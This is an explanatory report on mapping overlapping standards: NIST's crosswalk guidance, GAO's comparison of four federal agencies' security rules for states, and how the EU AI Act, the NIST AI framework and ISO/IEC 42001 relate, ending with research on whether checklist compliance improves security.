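Information security had overlapping standards well before AI did, and companies manage them mainly with crosswalks, which are tables that match the requirements of one document to those of another. NIST has published detailed instructions for making them. The clearest example of their limits is four American agencies that drew on one catalogue of controls and still gave state governments different rules.

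### Why companies map their controls

A company can easily end up using four security documents at once. Suppose a payroll firm serves a US federal agency that requires controls from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls in 20 families. Its other customers ask for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It takes card payments, so it must comply with PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Its directors also use NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which lists outcomes an organisation should achieve.

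All four documents apply to the accounts of employees who leave. An auditor could list the 40 people who left during the year, check when the firm closed each account and file the results. If the firm knows which item in each document applies, it can use this one test as evidence for all four.

The same evidence can show compliance with one standard and a breach of another. SP 800-53 lets an organisation set its own deadline for closing accounts, while PCI DSS requires it to close them immediately. A firm that set a three-day deadline and took two days would comply with SP 800-53 but breach PCI DSS. The evidence also has to come from the right computers, since a check of the payroll system doesn't show whether the card system complies.

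*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) gives other reasons to map. A company may want to know which parts of a new standard its existing controls fail to cover, what its suppliers' products must be able to do, or what changed between two versions of a document.

### What a link between two items can mean

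Scarfone and colleagues, who wrote NIST's instructions, complain that many mappings record only that two items are related. In their example, a table links another standard's "identity governance" control to AC-2, the SP 800-53 control on managing accounts. A reader can't tell whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, one must come before the other, or they merely overlap. So a company that has the identity governance control doesn't know whether it has also dealt with AC-2. Many mappers also don't explain what their table is for, so users have to guess and still read both documents.

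NIST asks people making a crosswalk to first state what it is for. They should record who will read the table and why, what kinds of item it links, in which direction, and how complete it is. One sentence can be enough to state the purpose, such as "Security officers need to know how far meeting standard A will help them satisfy standard B." If a document has 10 broad items, 100 narrower ones and 1,000 detailed ones, linking all 1,000 detailed items may take too long. Scarfone and colleagues recommend keeping the strongest direct links, because a table full of weak ones would be of little use.

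The mapper then chooses a relationship style, which determines what the table can record about each pair.

| Style | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain crosswalk | That two items are related | A CSF outcome on finding vulnerabilities and an SP 800-53 control on assessing controls |
| Supportive | How one item helps to achieve another | Issuing digital certificates helps an organisation manage the identities of its devices |
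| Set theory | How far two items overlap | A rule on access to all assets contains a rule on access to data and devices |
| Structural | Which item is part of which | A CSF category and its subcategories |

A plain crosswalk is the quickest to make and suits a reader who only wants to know where to find more information. NIST itself uses this style for the references it publishes with the CSF. (NIST keeps the word "crosswalk" for this style alone.)

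In the supportive style, the mapper can record whether the supporting item is one way to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. For example, digital certificates are one way to manage device credentials, so a company without them may still comply by other means. If certificates were integral to the requirement, a company without them would not comply. The style also has labels for items that are identical, equivalent, contrary or unrelated.

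In the set-theory style, the mapper labels one item as equal to another, a subset of it, a superset of it, intersecting with it or unrelated to it. The mapper must also state whether the comparison is based on the items' wording, their meaning or the result of carrying them out. For example, the CSF and NIST's Privacy Framework have almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, but the CSF uses "users" where the Privacy Framework uses "individuals". The sentences only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words cover the same people. If "users" is the narrower word, the CSF item is a subset of the other in meaning.

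The direction of a subset relationship also matters. The CSF requires an organisation to manage and protect physical access to its assets, and the Privacy Framework requires it to manage access to data and devices. NIST treats the CSF item as the superset, so a company that meets it also meets the privacy item, but a company that meets only the privacy item may have left other assets unprotected.

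Only the supportive style has a label for contradictions. In a set-theory table, two items with incompatible requirements on the same subject would probably appear as "intersects with", the same label as compatible items that partly overlap. A company looking for conflicts between its obligations could easily miss one.

The structural style requires the least judgement because it copies a document's own hierarchy. It doesn't show whether an organisation needs every subcategory to achieve the category.

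Finally, the mapper judges each pair. Scarfone and colleagues advise trying a sample first, asking other experts to review it, and writing down the reason for each link. Judgement still plays a large part, because two links with the same label can differ greatly in strength. For example, a control that covers nine tenths of another and one that covers a tenth of it are both labelled subsets. NIST lets mappers add a strength score but prescribes no method for choosing it.

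### Mapping through a hub

Like the 74 documents in the MIT repository, security documents take far fewer tables to link if each is mapped only to one hub document. Linking 25 documents this way takes 24 tables instead of 300 (25 × 24 ÷ 2).

A hub also reduces upkeep. If each of the 25 documents has a new edition every five years, five change in an average year. Each change affects 24 of the 300 direct tables, so the tables need 120 revisions a year. With a hub, a new edition of an ordinary document affects one table and a new edition of the hub affects all 24, for an average of fewer than ten revisions a year.

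NIST runs an online catalogue of mappings that works this way. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) shows how a user can compare the CSF with SP 800-171, NIST's security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information, through the links both have to SP 800-53. Requirement 3.4.1 of SP 800-171, on configurations and inventories, leads to the SP 800-53 control for keeping an inventory of system components, which leads to four CSF outcomes. Two are close matches, because they concern inventories of hardware and of software. The other two concern maintaining hardware and monitoring systems for signs of attack, which an inventory helps with but does not achieve.

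The hub can also make two documents look related when they aren't. Suppose document A requires items 1 to 4, the hub requires items 3 to 6, and document B requires items 5 to 8. A shares items 3 and 4 with the hub and B shares items 5 and 6, so each overlaps half the hub, but A and B have nothing in common. A company that complied with A and saw both documents linked to the hub might think it was halfway to complying with B, when it had met none of B's requirements.

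Whether a link through the hub is safe depends on the type of relationship at each end.

| A compared with the hub | B compared with the hub | What follows for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | They are equal |
| Subset | Superset | A is a subset of B |
| Subset | Subset | Nothing |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |

A plain crosswalk doesn't record the type of relationship, so a reader can't tell which row applies. Even for the top row, "equal", Keller and colleagues warn that implementing one item does not imply compliance with the other. When links are derived by chaining mappings, one mapper may have compared meanings while another compared results, and small differences can add up. NIST describes these derived links as a starting point for a person's own analysis and does not verify them. It also hasn't checked every direct mapping in the catalogue, since outside experts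 submit some of them.

The tables can also fail to show a real overlap, as they would if A and B both required item 9 but the hub did not.

A more detailed hub reduces both errors. A hub that contained items 1 to 8 would correctly show that A and B share nothing. This is a reason to use SP 800-53 as the hub rather than the much shorter CSF, though mapping a document to a longer catalogue takes more work. Linking two AI frameworks only through a short list of broad risks could produce the same errors.

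### Four agencies with one catalogue

Four US federal agencies share sensitive data with state governments and set security rules for it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) shares health insurance data, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tax data, the FBI criminal records, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) personal data that states use to run their programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the four sets of rules in *Cybersecurity* (2020).

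All four agencies had based their rules partly on SP 800-53, so in principle a state could easily map the rules to one another. But SP 800-53 leaves blanks in many controls for each organisation to fill in. One control, for example, requires an organisation to lock an account after a certain number of failed logins, and the organisation chooses the number. GAO compared how the agencies had handled 616 controls of this kind.

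| Agency | Requirements compared | Values that differ from another agency's | Requirements no other agency has |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | 281 | 139 (49%) | 54 (19%) |
| IRS | 220 | 131 (60%) | 5 (2%) |
| FBI | 118 | 72 (61%) | 24 (20%) |
| SSA | 61 | 48 (79%) | 3 (5%) |

Across the four agencies, 390 of 680 requirements had a differing value and 86 had no counterpart. The remaining 204 (30%) were shared with at least one other agency and had no differing values.

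These figures overstate the disagreement in the rules as a whole. GAO chose the 616 controls, out of 1,682 in the catalogue, because agencies had to set values in them. It also counted each agency's version separately, so one disagreement among all four adds four to the total.

A state could often satisfy every agency by adopting the strictest value, although GAO calls the values "conflicting". CMS required states to lock an account after three failed logins within 15 minutes, and the IRS after no more than three within 120 minutes. The FBI allowed up to five, and SSA required a limit between three and five. A state that locked accounts after three failures within 120 minutes would meet all four rules, provided CMS accepted the longer window as stricter than its own. The FBI wanted states to keep audit records for one year, SSA for three, the IRS for seven and CMS for ten, so keeping all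 records for ten years would satisfy all four.

Meeting the strictest value can be expensive, however. A state that kept its police systems' records for ten years would store ten times as much as the FBI required. It could instead keep the agencies' data apart, but one state told GAO it had to buy extra software and hardware to run separate environments. A crosswalk that linked the four rules only by their SP 800-53 control would show none of this, because it would put all four on the same row.

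GAO also surveyed the chief information security officers of the states, territories and the District of Columbia, and 50 of 55 replied. Thirty-eight reported at least moderate variation in the values the agencies set. Of the 46 who answered a question about the effects, at least 34 reported moderate to very great increases in time, staff hours and costs. One official said dealing with the differences left less time for securing the state's data.

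Twenty-four states estimated that they spent between $43.8 million and $67 million on at least 188 federal assessments from 2016 to 2018, or roughly $230,000 to $360,000 per assessment. The federal agencies spent about $45 million on assessments over three financial years. The states' figures may be too high, because they are estimates by officials who presumably want fewer audits. They also cover the whole cost of being assessed, so they don't show how much the differences between the rules added.

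Some of that cost came from duplicated inspections. Three officers told GAO that separate agencies had interviewed them about the same password policies and network settings. The agencies were not comfortable relying solely on one another's assessments, and they had some reason not to be. The IRS had read other agencies' findings but found them unhelpful because they covered different systems, and the FBI requires states to keep criminal justice data separate from other data.

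The agencies also defended the differences. IRS rules reflect legal limits on disclosing tax information. SSA had exchanged data with states since the late 1970s, long before SP 800-53 existed, and kept wording that states already knew. GAO accepted that agencies may have legitimate reasons to differ but wanted them to write those reasons down. The FBI and the IRS had each documented its reasons for its unique requirements. SSA could not produce its records, and CMS's were incomplete.

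By February 2026, GAO had closed 11 of its 12 recommendations as implemented. The IRS, SSA and the FBI had all brought their rules closer to SP 800-53, and GAO says SSA has removed most of the differences GAO originally found. The IRS now checks whether it can use another agency's results instead of doing its own full assessment. SSA accepts outside assessments if they match the scope and depth of its own. The remaining recommendation is for CMS, which has revised its rules but has not documented how it consulted the other agencies and the states.

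The agencies therefore converged a good deal without adopting a single text, but how much the states benefited is less clear. GAO describes the burden as "potentially reduced" and gives no new figures for staff hours or costs. It also closed its two recommendations to the White House budget office partly because of wider plans to harmonise cyber rules, and those plans have since run into trouble.

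### American efforts to harmonise cyber rules

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counted 117 federal cyber regulations for private companies, issued by 37 agencies. Eighty of them require companies to send the government information such as incident reports, security plans or audit results. In finance alone, 15 regulations require incident reports. GAO describes the rules as "potentially" duplicative because it grouped them by type of report, and it did not establish how many companies have to send the same information twice.

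The difficulty is easier to see in three rules from agencies all within the Department of Homeland Security. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) compared them in June.

| Agency | Status in June 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | In force | "Without delay" | National Response Center |
| Transportation Security Administration | Proposed | 24 hours | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
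| CISA | Proposed | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | CISA |

The operator of a pipeline at a port might have to follow all three. It could meet every deadline by reporting immediately, but it would still have to write to two recipients and apply different definitions of an incident. The Coast Guard declined to adopt CISA's definition because it considers the two rules to have different purposes.

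CISA's proposal, which would cover about 316,000 organisations, includes a form of mutual recognition. A company that already reports to another regulator would not have to report to CISA if the other rule was similar enough in content and timing and the two agencies had agreed to share the reports. The Congressional Research Service adds two reasons for caution about going further: nobody knows how many facilities the overlap affects, and a uniform rule might lose the benefits of reporting designed for one industry.

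Progress has been slow. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 called for a plan to harmonise the rules, but the executive branch paused that work after an order in March 2025 required a review of infrastructure policy. The review was still under way in June 2026, according to GAO, and a forum where regulators could coordinate had been inactive since late 2024. CISA missed an October 2025 legal deadline for its final rule and later aimed for September 2026. The administration promised to streamline cyber rules in a national strategy published in March 2026, but by July it had not released any plans for carrying out the strategy.

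Companies remain dissatisfied with overlapping cybersecurity rules. At a panel in September 2025, industry representatives discussed standard terminology as one improvement, according to GAO. A year later, representatives of three sectors said conflicting and redundant rules made their work much harder, Geller (2026) reports in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*.

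The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director is responsible for coordinating these efforts. Its director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CISA's final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). By November he was leaving the government after clashing with other officials over AI security, Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*. The White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026) announced his successor the next day.

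### What a crosswalk saves

Crosswalks most clearly save reading time. Somebody comparing the CSF with SP 800-171 can start with a handful of likely matches instead of checking each CSF outcome against the SP 800-171 requirements. A good crosswalk also lets a company use one test as evidence for several audits, provided the systems, dates and required values all match.

AI may reduce the need for crosswalks. *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* (Pearl, 2026) argues that AI-driven compliance has made it less important than ever to fix inefficient cyber rules. This is plausible for reading documents and preparing reports, but a state that has to keep records for ten years must still store them.

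A crosswalk can show that a requirement is missing, but an organization still has to meet it. In a table of the four agencies' rules, the 86 requirements in GAO's sample that only one agency imposed would have empty cells for the other three. One was an IRS rule that a mobile device must be wiped after ten failed logins. A state that followed only the other three agencies' rules would have to introduce and test this control, and couldn't rely on its existing evidence. The crosswalk also wouldn't show whether the control protects anyone.

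Crosswalks also go out of date. When NIST replaced version 1.1 of the CSF with version 2.0 in 2024, the identifier for the outcome on managing identities changed from PR.AC-1 to PR.AA-01, so older tables use an identifier that isn't in the current version. NIST keeps its mappings separate from the documents so that mappers can update them without waiting for a new edition, and each entry in its catalogue lists the versions compared.

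Even rules that agencies have deliberately aligned can drift apart. When CMS wrote its rules for states in 2015, it consulted other agencies and added controls that the IRS and SSA considered essential. The IRS, SSA and FBI then updated their rules while CMS left its text unchanged, and by 2020 GAO found that the CMS rules differed from those of both the IRS and SSA.

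## Mapping the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 to one another

The four federal agencies in GAO's comparison all wrote security rules for states and drew on the same catalogue. The three documents that AI companies most want to map are less alike. The EU AI Act is a law, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard. A bank that lends in both Europe and the United States might use all three, and could often save work by using the same test report for each. But each document leads to a different kind of verdict, and readers can miss this in a table of matching clauses.

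### What each document governs

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a conceptual paper by the programme manager Vinod Dhiman, compares the texts of the three documents. The table below summarises that comparison and adds definitions of risk from Arcangelo Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*.

| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law | Voluntary | Voluntary, though customers can demand it |
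| What it governs | An AI system, and the companies that provide, use, import or distribute it | The process of managing a system's risks | An organisation's management of its AI |
| Meaning of "risk" | Probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment | Probability of an event and size of its consequences | Effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives |
| How risk is decided | Mainly by whether the system's purpose is on a list | By repeated measurement in context | By the organisation's own assessment |
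| Evidence | Technical documentation, logs, a conformity assessment | The organisation's own records and test results | A certificate from an outside auditor |
| Enforcement | Regulators, who can impose fines | None directly | Loss of the certificate or of customers |

The definitions of risk can lead to different answers about the same system. Suppose a bank's scoring system wrongly refuses loans to people from one district, and the bank can easily lend the money to others. The risk to the bank's objectives is small, but the Act counts the harm to the applicants in full. ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this gap by also requiring an organisation to assess a system's effects on individuals and society where those could be serious. Leone de Castris, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, adds that making a product work as intended and stopping it from harming people may require different methods.

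Dhiman's account of the Act is mostly accurate, but the law is less rigid than the largely static list of risk levels he describes. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, as long as the provider documents that judgement and registers the system. Once a system counts as high-risk, Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The list therefore mostly determines who has duties, and the provider's own assessment shapes how it meets them.

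His table also gives the maximum fine as 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which is the limit for banned uses of AI. The limit for breaches of the high-risk duties is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. He describes the NIST framework in one place as governing a risk management process and in another as governing an AI system in its context. Both descriptions are fair, because an organisation applies the process to particular systems.

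All three documents call for risk management throughout a system's life, record-keeping, human oversight and attention to suppliers, but their clauses rarely match one to one. Article 10 of the Act covers the data behind a particular high-risk system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001's data controls concern the organisation's general practice. A crosswalk would put the two on the same row, even though a company could have a good data policy and no record of how it chose the data for a particular high-risk system.

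### Three verdicts on one credit-scoring system

One of Dhiman's worked examples is a bank that uses AI to score credit applicants. The Act classes the system as high-risk because Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes judging whether individuals are creditworthy. Nobody has to show that this particular system is dangerous. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the Commission's draft guidelines make the system's intended purpose decisive. A provider must assess that purpose before selling the system, whether or not anyone has used it yet.

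The bank could not easily avoid this classification. The exemption for low-risk systems does not cover systems that profile people, as a credit scorer does. Dividing the work among several AI agents would probably not help, because the draft guidelines treat systems that jointly influence a decision about a person as a single system. Buying the scores from abroad would probably fail too, because the Act covers providers and users in other countries if the output is used in the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

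Under the NIST framework, the bank's staff would measure the system's errors in the setting where they use it. Suppose a test on past loans shows that it would have wrongly refused 6% of creditworthy applicants under 30 and 5% of older ones. The staff then have a person review every refusal close to the cut-off, which reduces the rates to 3% and 2.5%. They might reasonably record the remaining risk as modest, but another bank with the same figures might not, because the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will accept.

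As with the CV tool, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would examine how the bank manages its AI and could issue a certificate without measuring refusal rates. Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

| Document | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | A different intended purpose, or an amended list |
| NIST framework | Modest remaining risk | New test results, or a lower tolerance for risk |
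| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certified | An audit that finds the bank's management failing |

Dhiman recommends recording all three verdicts so that a favourable measurement never overrides a legal duty. Another reason to record all three is that they change at different times. If a recession made the model less accurate and the error rate for younger applicants rose to 12%, the measured risk would no longer be modest, but the legal class would stay the same and the certificate would probably remain valid until the next audit. If the bank used the model only to detect financial fraud, which Annex III excludes from its entry on credit, the system could lose its high-risk status without becoming more accurate. If a register combined the three into one "medium" rating, staff could not tell from it which part to revise.

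A system can also be harmful without being legally high-risk. A companion chatbot might measurably harm teenagers who come to depend on it, but it would not be high-risk under Annex III unless its purpose were listed there. A company that relied on the legal class alone could miss that harm.

The bank could reuse evidence across the three documents more easily than conclusions. It could use the same model documentation, bias tests, decision logs and assessment of effects on fundamental rights for all three. Dhiman expects this to avoid much duplicated work, which is plausible, but he has not tried his scheme in a company and leaves measuring the savings to future research.

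### How late standards delayed the law

The Act leaves much of the detail of its requirements for high-risk systems to harmonised standards. Under Article 40, once the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopt a standard the Commission requested, the Commission can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

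This presumption of conformity is valuable to a provider because it shifts the burden of proof. If a bank follows the standard, a regulator who thinks its system breaks the law has to show why. The standard is voluntary, but a bank that uses other methods has to justify them itself.

The European Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, so the people writing them had to work from a changing text. Golpayegani and colleagues, who were building a vocabulary for the Act at the same time, had to revise their work for seven versions of the law between April 2021 and July 2024.

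| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU adopts the amendment that postpones the high-risk duties |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard for the Act, EN 18286 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for most high-risk systems |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard |
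| 2 December 2027 | New start for uses on the Annex III list, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in products such as medical devices |

The dates for the standard come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Under the original timetable, providers would have had to meet the high-risk duties for more than two months before any harmonised standard took effect.

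The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which give the official reasons for the law, lawmakers blame late standards and guidance, and member states that were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. They say that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. Late standards were therefore only part of the cause, and recitals may leave out political reasons, but the delay of a common standard clearly helped to delay the law that relied on it.

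The delay may last longer than 16 months for some systems. The amendment confirms a grace period for any type and model of high-risk system that a company lawfully puts on the market before the duties begin. The company can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Postponing the start date gives more systems time to qualify. For example, a provider that starts selling a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could avoid duties that would bind a competitor who starts in January 2028.

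The Commission originally proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Providers would not have had to comply without them, but slow drafting could have postponed the law again. The final text sets fixed dates and requires the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. If the remaining standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless the EU passes another amendment.

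Most of the detail on how to meet the Act's requirements is still missing. EN 18286 covers the quality management system a provider must have, meaning its policies and procedures for complying with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite. A bank's supplier that follows EN 18286 still has to work out for itself how to meet the rules on data, human oversight and accuracy, at least until harmonised standards cover them.

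The EU might have moved faster by accepting ISO/IEC 42001, which was available from December 2023. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the ISO standard did not fully match the final Act, which left it outside the European programme. The decision was defensible because an auditor can certify an organisation that manages risks to its own objectives well, but the Act is meant to protect other people. However, it led to a second management standard, and a provider that wants a certificate for customers worldwide and the presumption of conformity in Europe may need to follow both.

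Leaving the detail to standards bodies also gives unelected experts a large part in deciding what the law requires in practice. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would help outsiders check whose interests the standards serve, but wider consultation could slow the work.

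### What the AI crosswalks contain

Several organisations have published tables or vocabularies that connect these documents to each other and to lists of risks. These mappings differ most in how precisely they define their links.

| Crosswalk | What it connects | Relationships stated |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's tables | NIST's framework and other standards and guidelines | None |
| *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* | The Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, under eight headings | None in the published table |
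| OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* | 51 vulnerabilities and the controls in 25 frameworks | None in OWASP's description |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | The Eticas risk taxonomy and 18 frameworks | Exact, close, broad, narrow or related |
| Leone de Castris | Sources of risk and hazards, drawn from four frameworks | None |
| Golpayegani and colleagues | AI systems, their purposes and their risks, in terms taken from the Act and ISO standards | Formal relations that software can read |

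NIST has published tables that relate its framework to international standards and to other countries' guidelines. One of them, from January 2023, lists the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI alongside similar ideas in the European Commission's proposed AI Act. The EU later changed the proposal substantially, so anyone using that table today could be comparing NIST's framework with rules that never became law.

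On 1 September 2026, a month after the new edition of its top ten list, OWASP released a crosswalk that maps 51 vulnerabilities to 25 frameworks. The vulnerabilities come from four lists covering language models, AI agents and data security. The frameworks include MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and documents from NIST and ISO. OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find the controls for a particular vulnerability and to look for gaps. A developer worried about prompt injection, for example, could look up that entry to find the relevant controls in each framework.

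This is a good use of a crosswalk, because the developer needs only a list of measures to consider. Treating a control as proof that the vulnerability is gone would be riskier. Upkeep could also take considerable work, since a new edition of one framework might require checking the links for up to 51 vulnerabilities.

The auditing firm Eticas describes the relationships between frameworks most carefully. It labels each link using a standard set of terms for connecting vocabularies, and groups the frameworks by authority so that a link to a law doesn't look equivalent to a link to a research paper. For leaks of personal data, Eticas found an exact match in four frameworks, including IBM's and MIT's. It found only a narrow match in the EU AI Act, because the relevant part of Article 15 concerns attacks on confidentiality and a model can leak data without being attacked.

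The risk of unequal outcomes between protected groups has ten links to eight frameworks, of which nine are close, one is broad and none is exact. One reason for the lack of exact links is that the documents contain different kinds of thing. Discrimination is a harm, whereas the corresponding item in ISO/IEC 42001 is an instruction to carry out an impact assessment, and an organisation could complete one and still discriminate.

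Even these labels depend on judgement. Galdon Clavell and colleagues label the Act's ban on social scoring a close match for unequal outcomes, but elsewhere in the paper they call it a distinct and narrower provision, so a second reviewer might well have chosen "narrow". They also argue that mapping one risk once "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". That goes too far if it is read to mean that one test would satisfy seven sets of rules, because a regulator enforcing Article 15 would want to know about attacks in particular.

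Leone de Castris tried merging documents instead of linking them. Writing for the AI Standards Hub, a British project, he compared ISO/IEC 42001, the ISO guidance on AI risk management, NIST's framework and a Chinese government framework, and produced a single list. It matches sources of risk, such as poor data or too little human oversight, with hazards, such as discriminatory outputs or damage to property. He calls the list tentative and incomplete. It is short enough for a company to start from, but it doesn't show which framework each entry came from, so the company couldn't use it to find the clause it has to meet.

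Golpayegani and colleagues, by contrast, designed their work for software to use. They built an ontology, a formal description of concepts and the relations between them, and an accompanying vocabulary. A company could use them to record a system's purpose, the risks that purpose carries, and the controls that reduce those risks. A program could then search the records for systems likely to be high-risk under the Act. The researchers later merged their work into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, the World Wide Web Consortium vocabulary to which Eticas also links its categories. The group that maintains the vocabulary agreed the additions by consensus.

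Few AI taxonomies come in a form that software can use in this way. Most exist only as text in research papers, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, and MIT publishes its repository as a spreadsheet. IBM and Eticas provide machine-readable versions. A shared format would make links between taxonomies easier to update and search, but any mistaken link would also appear in every program that used it.

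None of these projects appears to have published a test of whether outside users draw the right conclusions from its links. Eticas benchmarked its auditing method but not its links, which its staff review by hand. Golpayegani and colleagues come closest. They wrote questions that their ontology had to answer, such as whether a system is high-risk, and they review how researchers and companies have adopted earlier versions. Adoption suggests that people find the vocabulary useful, but two companies could still describe the same system differently.

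A proper but fairly simple test would be to give several compliance teams the same crosswalk and the same file on a credit-scoring system, ask them which duties the evidence meets, and compare their answers with those of lawyers who have read the full documents. The test would also show whether the more detailed labels help people or only take longer to write.

### Laws that give credit for following a framework

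Some laws give a legal benefit to organisations that follow outside standards or frameworks. The best-known American example for AI is Colorado's original AI act, passed in 2024, which dealt with discrimination by AI in important decisions such as lending and hiring. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the act recognised both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which allows an accused company to escape liability by proving certain facts.

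Besides following a framework, the company had to show that it had discovered the violation, for example by testing its own system, and had corrected it. The defence would have rewarded a lender for checking its scoring system, finding that it refused too many creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group, and fixing it. Without such a reward, a company that fears punishment for whatever it finds has a reason not to test.

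The two named documents would have been hard to use for different reasons. NIST certifies no one and its framework leaves most choices to users, so a lender and the state's attorney general could have argued at length over whether the lender had followed it. An ISO certificate is easier to produce in court, but it covers how the lender manages AI and doesn't show whether the scoring system discriminates. NIST is also revising its framework, so a law that refers to it has to specify which edition applies.

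Naming a framework in a law also gives companies a reason to adopt it regardless of its quality. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by accepting equivalent frameworks, as Colorado did, but someone then has to decide which frameworks qualify.

Colorado postponed the start of the act to June 2026 and replaced it the same year, so companies had little or no time to rely on the defence, and we can't tell whether it would have led them to test their systems more.

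The EU's presumption of conformity gives a similar benefit, but the Commission decides whether a standard fits the law before any provider can rely on it. Colorado instead named documents written for other purposes and left courts to judge each case. The European method took more than three years to produce its first AI standard. Colorado could offer its defence immediately, but the link between the framework and the harm was much looser.

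The EU also lets compliance with one of its laws count toward compliance with another. A high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, counts as meeting those of the AI Act to the extent that its maker's formal declaration of conformity covers them. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, where product safety laws, such as those for medical devices, already protect people as well as the AI Act does, and to specify which AI Act duties can be limited as a result.

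This amounts to a crosswalk with legal force, and the European Union has set stricter conditions for it than most published crosswalks do. The other law must not only cover the same subject but also give equal or greater protection on the point in question, and the change must not reduce protection overall.

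## Whether passing a checklist makes a system safer

The EU's presumption of conformity and Colorado's original defence both reward companies for following a document. These rewards help the public only if companies that follow the document run safer systems. Researchers have studied this question for longer in information security than in AI, and have found that an organisation can pass an audit and still be easy to attack. Auditors certified the retailer Target against the payment card standard, PCI DSS, in September 2013, and two months later it suffered a large data breach. One breach doesn't show that compliance is useless, because Target might have been less secure without the standard.

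### How compliance and safety come apart

Checkbox compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement without achieving the protection its authors intended. It can happen without anybody lying.

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them, not because the rules help with the work. When the rules and the work conflict, the organisation keeps the two loosely connected and avoids close inspection. A company might publish an AI policy because customers ask for one, while its recruiters go on using their ranking tool as before.

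The accounting professor Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they often check its internal controls and records instead. The organisation then learns to produce good records. For example, an auditor might confirm that a manager signed off a bias test every month but never check whether the test could detect bias.

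Measures can also lose their value when people have a reason to hit a target, as the economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell both observed. In American employment law, a common rule of thumb is that a hiring process deserves a closer look if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women to a first interview, a ratio of 0.78. The employer could raise the ratio to 0.82 by advancing 20 more women whom it intends to reject at the next stage, without changing who gets a job.

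### What three security standards leave open

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for security problems that would remain even if an organisation followed a standard perfectly. They examined PCI DSS, the IRS's Publication 1075 on protecting tax data, and CIP 007-6, a mandatory power grid standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

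Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in security, each read the IRS document line by line and recorded every problem they saw. They then compared notes and dropped any issue they did not all agree on. Their independent findings were consistent (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82), so they divided up the other two documents, with at least three people reading each. They also rated every issue by how likely it was to cause trouble and how bad the trouble would be.

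They ended up with 148 issues and rated three as extremely high risk, 25 as high, 60 as moderate and 60 as low. They traced the issues to four root causes.

| Root cause | IRS | PCI DSS | NERC | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vulnerability: following the rule exposes data | 37 | 7 | 1 | Technicians may restore a backup without checking whether an attacker has infected it (IRS) |
| Unenforceable control | 3 | 0 | 0 | Guards and badge checks apply even to staff who handle tax data at home (IRS) |
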